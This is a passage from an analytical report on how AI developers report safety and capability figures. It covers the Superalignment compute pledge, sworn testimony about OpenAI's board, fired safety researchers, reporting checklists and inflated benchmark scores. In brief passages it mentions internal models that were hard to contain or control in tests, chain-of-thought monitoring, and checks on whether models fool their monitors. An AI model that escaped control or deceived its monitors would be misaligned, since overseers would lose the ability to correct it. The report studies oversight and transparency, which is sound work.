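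The petition looks more like joint lobbying by staff and executives than bargaining between them. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

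Staff put more direct pressure on executives in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Irish Times reported that employees at several companies urged their leaders to pause development. Two days after Coxon's announcement, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". The same week, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Staff pressure may have contributed, but Altman was already discussing the need for a slowdown with the White House in July.

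Astral Codex Ten, which supports organisers who want to go further, suggests that staff groups demand data on how developers divide their computing power and on how quickly AI is automating research. The groups could also set a deadline for developers to hire outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The blog says these groups are unlikely to seek official union status, partly because a majority union has less legal freedom to campaign on issues unrelated to work. Employers have no duty to bargain with groups that lack this status or to give them information, so the groups would have to rely on how hard their members are to replace.

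American law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. It doesn't generally protect supervisors, who may include some of the most senior researchers, and it is less clear whether it protects protests over what a company sells. Google fired at least 28 workers, or about 50 by the protesters' count, after sit-ins in 2024 against a cloud contract with Israel. Google said they had disrupted its offices. The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the company had retaliated against them for protected activity, and HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* found no public outcome by the autumn of 2026.

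Staff need no legal protection to threaten to resign. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's managers worry a great deal about losing staff and have made no layoffs in years. But Mint argues that layoffs across the technology industry have weakened workers' leverage since 2018, when protests at Google helped end a Pentagon contract. Resigning also has a drawback as a way to obtain hidden figures, since the person who leaves loses access to them.

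People who leave may not feel free to talk either. Some DeepMind contracts in Britain bar staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that a Google executive told staff on October 30 that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against staff who left. Google then dropped the lifelong restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. By December, according to Steinhorn, it was looking at amending those too. Whistleblower law overrides such clauses for some disclosures, but one employee said the clause could intimidate people even if a court wouldn't enforce it.

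### Would a union be a good check on safety?

Andrias argues that the people who build AI can see its risks before regulators or the public do. They are also well placed to know which figures to ask for. Someone who had run a hacking test, for example, would know to ask how many attempts the model had and which results the company left out, where an outsider might ask for the model's score.

A union could also help honest managers. Astral Codex Ten points out that developers struggle to make credible promises because nobody inside can hold them to their word, which an independent staff body could do. A union might also make it riskier for developers to dismiss people who raise concerns, an issue that has drawn attention since OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October. And two unions might agree on a limit that their employers fear to negotiate directly because of antitrust law, though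 the blog concedes that some such deals would be legally borderline.

The main weakness of the idea is that staff have interests of their own. Many hold shares or options, and Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public, so an impressive capability figure or a reassuring safety figure could make employees richer. A union whose members cared mostly about pay and jobs might also drop a demand for incident data in return for a better offer on pay or jobs. The DeepMind campaign shows that AI staff will organise over something other than money. But it is about military use, and Sofia Liguori, a researcher who helped organise it before resigning in October, said many colleagues accept the argument that the West needs such technology to defend itself.

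A union with good access to information might not be able to share it, since a developer would probably insist on confidentiality before handing over sensitive results. The public could even end up with less information than before, because a developer whose staff used its system cards as evidence in negotiations would have a reason to put less in them. Some firms facing strong unions have similarly published less about their business.

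## What staff and board members say they were told

Without a union, staff learn most of a developer's safety figures from managers, and the public learns what managers said only when somebody repeats it. Nearly all the detailed accounts concern OpenAI. Many come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and a few come from former executives and directors who testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in spring 2026. The sworn accounts deserve more weight because lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can challenge a witness.

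### The pledge of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said at the top of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". The next sentence invited researchers to apply, so the figure was also part of a recruitment pitch. Leike seems to have taken it seriously, since AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes his post that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

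Ten months later both leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, cites six anonymous people who knew the team's work. All six said the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount from the ordinary research budget, which managers reset every quarter.

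Researchers could also ask for extra chips between budgets, but the sources said executives routinely turned this team down. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a director, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. If so, the team may have suffered because its leader lost influence. The sixth said the team had been short of chips from the start, which would mean the pledge probably never had a budget.

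Leike supported part of this on the record when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he gave no number. A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026, did give one. According to Tech Brew, it reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the compute, on the oldest hardware. That fits Kahn's account, but the two articles may share sources, so they don't count as two independent confirmations.

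It would also help to know how often OpenAI refused other teams. Chips were scarce in 2023, and few research groups would have got everything they asked for. A general shortage would explain the refusals, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI kept its promise, because a guaranteed share is supposed to protect a team from shortages.

### One promise, several amounts

Further down OpenAI's announcement, a longer version of the pledge spread the 20% "over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of it in the fourth.

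An invented example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and doubled that every year, to 200, 400 and then 800 units. Running one unit for a year gives one unit-year, so the company would have 1,500 unit-years to use over the four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | Total over four years | Share of all computing in the period |
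|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of capacity as it grows | 20 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of July 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of July 2023 capacity, every year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of July 2023 capacity for three years, then 17% | 1 | 20 | 1.3% |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. The first reading leaves out the words "secured to date", but many people have repeated the pledge that way. In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, US senators asked what OpenAI would do to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research.

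If the team got 1% to 2% of July 2023 capacity in its first year, it received 5% to 10% of what the first two readings required and 20% to 40% of what the third required. OpenAI was on schedule under the fourth reading, but that is a weak defense if the promise was to the team, because OpenAI disbanded the team long before the fourth year.

"Secured" is also ambiguous. It could mean only the chips a company is already running, or it could include chips on order. If half of the 100 units were still on order, 20% of the working capacity would be 10 units, not 20.

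The age of the hardware matters too. If a developer has 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones that are three times as fast, its total computing power is equivalent to 4,000 old chips. A team with 200 of the old chips then has 10% of the chips but only 5% of the computing power.

The largest dispute is over who was supposed to get the computing resources OpenAI promised for safety research. NDTV (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the senators that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to this research over several years. OpenAI added in its letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

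The 2023 announcement supports both readings of the 20% pledge. The short version mentions the 20% right after the new team and describes it as resources for "this effort". The longer version calls the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but adds that the company expected many teams to contribute, so OpenAI didn't invent the wider reading afterwards. However, both versions limit the pledge to the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, which is much narrower than "safety". Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is also safety work, and a developer that counted all of it could plausibly reach 20% without doing any of the research the announcement described. Altman's language was even looser in 2026, when Tech Brew quoted him as telling the New Yorker that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

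Missing the target isn't in itself a distortion, because the target was a promise about the next four years, not a claim about the developer's records. The statement to the senators comes closer to one, since it implied that OpenAI was meeting the commitment in 2024. The quarterly budgets could show whether it was, but OpenAI hasn't published them. There is fairly good evidence that people who joined the team got far less than the announcement led them to expect. The evidence that OpenAI misled the senators is weaker, because its defence depends on how much other teams received, and nobody outside the company has those numbers.

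Headcounts are another rough measure of safety effort. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of *artificial general intelligence*, AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, and that only about 16 remained. That would be a fall of almost half in a few months, but the figures are one former employee's estimates and, like the 20%, depend on whose work is counted as safety work.

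### What OpenAI's board heard about safety reviews

OpenAI's nonprofit board could fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it relied on him for much of what it knew. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel called the Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review risky models before their release. Several accusations against Altman concern what he told people about that panel.

The most specific claim appears in a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts. As *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises it, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, later learned that it had approved only one. If that is right, Altman's statement was false in the strict sense, because the panel's own record contradicted it. A director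 could easily have checked it by asking the panel for its decisions.

The book also describes an omission. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and Altman didn't tell the board.

Toner's sworn testimony supports the second story in outline. In a video deposition shown to the jury on the seventh day of the trial, she said the board learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the panel's approval, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. The article doesn't mention India, but the details otherwise fit. It also doesn't mention the three enhancements, so the evidence for that claim remains the book's insiders.

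The testimony about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, is stronger. Toner said OpenAI released it in November 2023 without a review by the panel, and that Altman told the board it didn't need one. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the panel. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Harrison Dupré doesn't name the model. It may well have been GPT-4 Turbo, since The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* describes an earlier Wall Street Journal report that Altman gave the board incorrect information at that launch. If so, two witnesses have testified under oath that Altman made similar statements about the same release, one to the board and one to a senior executive.

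Natasha McCauley, another director who left the board after Altman's return, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he said, according to Piedmont Exedra. Shivon Zilis, also a director, said the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it first. Murati complained that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). That resembles the kind of selective disclosure that Farrell and Gibbons modelled, though she was describing his management in general, not safety figures.

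All of these witnesses have relevant interests or loyalties. Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. Murati runs a rival AI company, but her testimony is harder to dismiss as a grudge because she also said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023. Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former law school dean, who said a board shouldn't tolerate a chief executive who falsely told others that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review. He was paid $1,500 an hour, and he assumed that Musk's side would prove the facts, so his testimony adds no evidence of what happened.

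Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that OpenAI's general response was that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to weaken a competitor. That may have been Musk's motive, but it doesn't settle what Altman told his board. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that on May 18 the jury found Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding and dismissed his claims. No court has ruled on whether the statements about the safety panel were false.

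Internal documents could provide more evidence, but the public has seen only extracts. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic. One of Sutskever's memos opens with a list of Altman's alleged habits, and Tech Brew reports that the first item is "Lying". Both men now run competing companies. They wrote the memos earlier, so present rivalry was not a motive, but the memos record what each man believed and are not the safety panel's own file. OpenAI commissioned an outside investigation after Altman's return, but according to the New Yorker it produced no written report.

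Amodei's notes also describe a commitment that changed without his knowledge. He had pushed for a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed the company to stop competing with a rival that was closer to building general AI safely, and to help that rival instead. As Microsoft's 2019 investment was closing, he discovered that Microsoft would get a veto over any such merger. The promise stayed in the charter, but a document the public couldn't see allowed Microsoft to stop OpenAI from keeping it.

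### Rushed tests and unpublished research

Staff have also complained about how OpenAI produced its figures. In 2023 the company promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. Three anonymous people told reporters that members of the safety team felt pressure in spring 2024 to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic dangers so that GPT-4 Omni could launch in May. The Sun Journal reported that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners.

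This would be a case of weak testing, since nobody in that account said that OpenAI altered a result.

WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, had left that year after concluding that it had become hard to publish rigorous work there. In a parting message, he described a tension between analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Others close to the team told the magazine that OpenAI had grown reluctant to release findings about AI's harm to the economy, such as lost jobs. OpenAI replied that the team rigorously studies disruption as well as benefits.

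If Cunningham is right, this was omission, and workers and the politicians they vote for lost the most from it. But the public can't compare the unpublished findings with the published ones, and a manager may reject a paper because it is poor. A list of the projects the team started, with the reason for dropping each one, would help show which explanation is right.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

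In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had publicly expressed alarm about AI. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on *chain-of-thought monitoring*, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. thezvi quotes a commentator who says all three were central to METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

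OpenAI says an internal investigation confirmed that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said their misconduct went further, and later referred to an additional breach of trust that the researchers hadn't mentioned, but it didn't publicly describe that breach. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

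The researchers say they believe OpenAI fired them for their safety advocacy and that the stated reasons were a pretext. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise from the month before to bring in outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

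Both versions could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people who hadn't criticised it. The public can't tell without knowing what the researchers shared, what the rules said and how the company had treated similar breaches. thezvi notes that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for its silence, but thinks its record makes scepticism reasonable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier OpenAI researcher, also says the company fired him on a pretext, after he took security concerns to the board. Neither side has publicly said that OpenAI published a false figure, so the dispute is evidence about how safely staff can pass on information, not about a particular distortion.

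Its effect on other staff could be large even if OpenAI was right. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did can't tell which conversations are safe, so careful people will probably say less than the rules allow. Under the earlier formula for leaks, if fifty people each have a 1% chance of revealing a false figure, there is a 39% chance that at least one does. If fear halves each person's chance, the chance that anyone reveals it falls to 22%, and the penalty needed to deter a false figure worth $10 million rises from about $25 million to about $45 million.

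Outside assessors could make up for some of that. OpenAI had publicly committed to using them before the dismissals, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to work inside the company. But an assessor with access to thousands of logs still needs staff to explain which ones matter. Pamela Mishkin, the former OpenAI employee who started the coalition of concerned staff, argues that such assessments depend on trust between assessors and safety researchers. Clear written rules, which the three requested, would restore some of that trust with little burden on OpenAI. But the dismissals also immediately led three well-informed people to put their concerns in a letter that reached the press.

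### Staff views of unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

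Neither company's response contradicted the main claim. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The report is useful evidence that staff know of test results the public hasn't seen, but much weaker evidence of how many do. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the workforce, and the people who talk to reporters aren't a random sample. An anonymous survey with a known response rate would give a better estimate. A gap between internal and public knowledge isn't distortion by itself, since a developer needs time to test a model before reporting on it. It would be distortion if the company had meanwhile told a regulator or investors that its strongest models were under control when its own tests showed otherwise.

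Investors could take the report as an advertisement, as they could Anthropic's figure for code written by Claude, but there is no sign that employees spoke in order to advertise.

### Whose accounts reach the public

Comparable accounts from other developers are fewer and less detailed. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he made accusations about the risks the company was taking but didn't identify any figure it had misreported. Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish papers that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals'. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

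The clearest admission about a capability figure comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Meta's results for its Llama 4 models had been "fudged a little bit", because the team used different versions of the model for different tests. Meta had earlier denied a separate accusation that it trained the models on test questions. LeCun didn't lead the team that built Llama 4 and had left Meta to start his own company. Similarly detailed public accounts from Elon Musk's xAI are hard to find.

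These accounts don't establish that OpenAI distorts more than the others, because an account becomes public only if somebody knows about the problem, is unhappy enough to talk and finds an interested reporter. Suppose two companies each have ten distortions, and each distortion has a 50% chance of coming out at the first company, which journalists watch closely, and a 5% chance at the second. The first will almost certainly face some bad headlines, while the second has a 60% chance of facing none (0.95^10). OpenAI makes the best-known AI product, had a very public fight over its leadership, and then faced a lawsuit that produced sworn testimony from its former executives. No other developer has had a comparable trial about what its chief executive told the board.

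Unhappy insiders notice some distortions more than others. Researchers who think their company is reckless will look for signs that it exaggerates its safety effort or plays down danger. Hardly anyone resigns because a developer made its models sound more dangerous than they are, so the lack of leaks about that kind of overstatement is poor evidence that it doesn't happen.

Some people who might otherwise speak stay silent because they could lose money. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or shares. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never used it. NDTV reported that the company then told the senators it wouldn't enforce its non-disparagement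 agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Before that change, the employees with the most shares, who were often the most senior and best informed, had the most to lose by talking.

Trials correct some of this bias, because lawyers can compel testimony from people who would never have called a reporter. But lawyers also choose which parts of a video deposition the jury sees, and Musk's lawyers chose the parts about Toner's concerns.

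## What published safety reports include, omit and overstate

System cards are public, while testimony depends on who is willing to talk. Researchers have used checklists to review developers' published documents, with the same questions for each company. Checklists are good at finding omissions but much worse at showing whether a missing figure would have made a model look safer or more dangerous. That usually becomes clear only when someone outside the company repeats the test.

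### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

The most detailed checklist is STREAM, a proposed reporting standard. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six categories, and developers can meet each one fully, partly or not at all. They can omit a sensitive detail without losing credit if an independent body has seen it and vouches for it.

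*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Category | What a developer should state | What the three reports contained |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would matter, a sample question | No sample questions |
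| Construction and marking | Number and type of questions, how they are marked | OpenAI explained its changes to one test, but not the effect of using an easy version of another |
| Elicitation | The exact model, which safeguards were on, how testers drew out its best performance | No full account of elicitation |
| Model's performance | Typical and best scores, uncertainty, number of runs | Only Google gave labelled margins of error for a virology test that all three used |
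| Comparison | How people score on the same test | Google left out experts' scores on the virology test; the other two gave them |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, and what result would have changed it | No concrete result that would have changed the conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so at most 23 apply to any one test. On its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google. For 16 of the 23, at least one developer had published at least part of what the standard requires. Security is therefore hard to accept as the reason for most of the gaps, since a rival had already released the same kind of detail.

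No developer met the other seven. Developers may have feared helping attackers, revealing commercial methods or letting test questions leak into training data. Reed and colleagues think a single sample question, with the dangerous parts blacked out, would carry little risk. On interpretation, Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't state how it would combine the results into a verdict.

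Reed and colleagues reviewed only three reports, all from companies that were already among the most open, and considered only one kind of danger. They left out experiments with human volunteers. All three researchers helped write the STREAM standard, and they accept that other readers could reasonably score some items differently, although they invited the companies to object before settling the scores. Their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time. STREAM measures only how well a developer describes a test, so a full description of a bad test would score highly.

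### Why a low score can mean little

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 30% on a test of fixing failed virology experiments, and concludes that the model would be little help to an attacker. If the testers allowed the model one attempt and no tools, a determined user might get it to score 45%. Even 30% is alarming if professional virologists average 25%, but much less so if they average 80%. And if the developer never stated what score would have worried it, it could have called 45% or 60% low as well, so the test had no real chance of changing its conclusion.

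Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with people. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published research. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison favors the model on the virology test because the experts had taken a harder version. Even so, the model looks more capable, and therefore more dangerous, with the experts' scores included than it did in Google's chart.

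OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, in a format where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends asking for every correct answer, and under that rule o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's figures did not show this nine-point improvement in a dangerous ability. OpenAI probably didn't choose the format to hide the improvement, since it stated which format it had used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. OpenAI had also made another of its biology tests harder than the original.

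Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question. Readers can't tell whether the questions test textbook knowledge or the kind of planning an attacker would need.

### Grades for companies and their promises

Broader indices cover more companies in less depth. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored what 12 companies commit to in their safety frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Five developers appear in both:

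| Developer | Overall index score (maximum 4.3) | Index grade for information sharing | Safety framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B− | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B− | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |

The index found that no company had run a *human uplift trial* on the flagship model under review. Such a trial measures whether people with access to the model do better at a dangerous task than people without it. Almost none of the companies had arranged an independent review of their safety tests. The index also concluded that reassuring public statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The reviewers based this accusation of overstated safety effort on their interpretation of public behaviour, and did not compare any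 stated figures with company records.

The Future of Life Institute's information-sharing grade measures more than disclosure, since it also gives credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. More fundamentally, the institute can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true. A developer that published thorough but false figures would therefore get a better grade than an honest one that published little.

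Stelling and colleagues separately scored companies' commitments to share test results, from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it had promised summaries to the public, governments, its staff and its board. OpenAI and Microsoft both got 64%, and Google DeepMind got 43% because it aimed to inform governments if a model posed a material risk to public safety but didn't commit to publishing results. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. The scores reflect the frameworks in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own and before several evaluators won the right to publish findings from their work inside developers, subject to redactions.

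A promise to share results is weak evidence that a company will do so, though some laws now penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks. xAI promised to publish test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues also noticed that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that Grok 4's scores on hacking tests exceeded them. The final version, from August 2025, had no such thresholds. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but this is one of the few cases in which the documents alone suggest that an omission favoured the developer.

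### Models that only the developer uses

Developers publish most system cards when they release a model, and by then their own staff may have used it for months. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it indicated that the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about the models that do sensitive internal work, such as writing training code or evaluating other models. Developers would report whether a model typically works without human steering for seconds, hours or days, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to get the model to fool its monitors. They would also repeat the main capability tests after each major internal update or every 90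 days, whichever came first.

This proposal doesn't measure what developers do now, but it includes examples of details they have released voluntarily. Anthropic reported that staff using its Mythos Preview model felt about four times as productive on average, and OpenAI reported that its researchers used Codex to monitor a training run. Such details inform regulators, but they also promote the developers' products. The share of code changes that no human checked would reflect poorly on developers, which is a reason to ask for it specifically.

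Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting the share of computing power that these models use, averaged over the month before publication. A developer could time publication to follow a flattering month, so a fixed reporting calendar would be safer.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and advertised that it beat competitors on standard tests by "meaningful margins". Google published no model card at the time. A six-page card followed three weeks later, and a longer report, which Reed and colleagues examined, came out in late June.

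In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise, made at an international summit in 2024, to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. The letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, called Google's delay in reporting "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The signatories also complained that Google's short model card had no substantive detail about outside testing, and that Google wouldn't confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part.

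Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said the institute and other outside testers rigorously check its models, including Gemini 2.5. This partly answered the question of who had tested the model, but not the complaint about timing. Google had called the March version a "preview" and had said in May that a fuller report would accompany the final release. The lawmakers wanted developers to be required to report as soon as the public could use a model, even if the company called it a preview.

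People were using the model for about three months before they could read the full report. The reason for the delay is unclear. The June results put Gemini at or near expert level on several biology tests, which a company might prefer to publish quietly, but the delay would look the same if a busy team had finished its paperwork late. Other companies also published little that year. Nolan notes that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

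### OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4

An outsider who repeats a test can show whether the published score was too high or too low. A well-known example is the score of OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, when other models solved less than 2% of the problems, OpenAI's chief research officer said that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power for each answer. Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

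The o3 model that OpenAI released was different from the one it had demonstrated. In Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, a member of OpenAI's technical staff explains that the company had made the public version cheaper and more useful in general. Epoch AI had also updated the set of problems in the meantime. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation also found the public o3 much weaker than the preview on its reasoning tests.

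The 25% figure was probably accurate for a model that customers couldn't buy. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, so OpenAI chose a favourable measure rather than making a false statement. The 25% figure still overstated the product's capability by a factor of about two and a half.

Epoch AI wasn't a fully independent tester. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and had the solutions to all but 50 of them. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admits that it hadn't explained this relationship clearly enough. Its published result is more credible because it was unflattering to OpenAI, its funder.

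Both scores are now out of date. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, results from 2025 aren't comparable with current ones because Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, which together make up 42% of the original 350. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solves 97.6% of the hardest tier.

In spring 2025 Meta promoted Llama 4 with a score from a leaderboard on which people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The score came from a version that developers couldn't get, and it again overstated the capability of the model they could use. Meta acknowledged the difference, according to *Nobody's perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks*, but denied artificially boosting its results. Yann LeCun later went further, saying the team had "fudged" them.

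A developer can also inflate its score by trying several versions and publishing the best, a practice that McCaslin and colleagues mention in their review of earlier research. Suppose ten versions are equally good, but their scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten will then score about 3 points above its true level on average, even though no result is false.

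### GPT-6 Astra's moving scores

Outsiders can also compare successive versions of the same document. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, in a blog post that it published, withdrew and republished within a few hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies to trace what changed:

| Score | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Next day |
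|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, rate of false statements | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, rate of false statements | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Astra, hardest FrontierMath tier | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, same tier | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same tier | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, exploiting software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Several of the afternoon changes made Astra look better. Its lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics grew from about 10 points to nearly 20, and its rate of false statements fell from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. OpenAI reversed most of these changes by the next day. It also made some changes that made Astra look worse by comparison, such as raising two Anthropic models' scores on a health test and doubling Sol's score for exploiting flaws. It later considered undoing the change to Sol's score because the new score came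 from a setting that customers couldn't buy.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. An engineer at Snorkel AI said late changes are common, but wanted companies to report what they changed and why. The changes went in different directions, which fits a rushed launch at least as well as a deliberate attempt to mislead. Still, the post wasn't widely accessible until late afternoon, so many of its first readers saw the version most favorable to Astra.

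Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, shows how much a true figure can leave out. OpenAI reported a score of 99.99%. The ARC Prize Foundation got 99.9% when it gave the model a powerful set of tools, but 63% with its standard set. Even the lower score beat that of every other public model, so OpenAI hardly needed the higher one to claim the lead.

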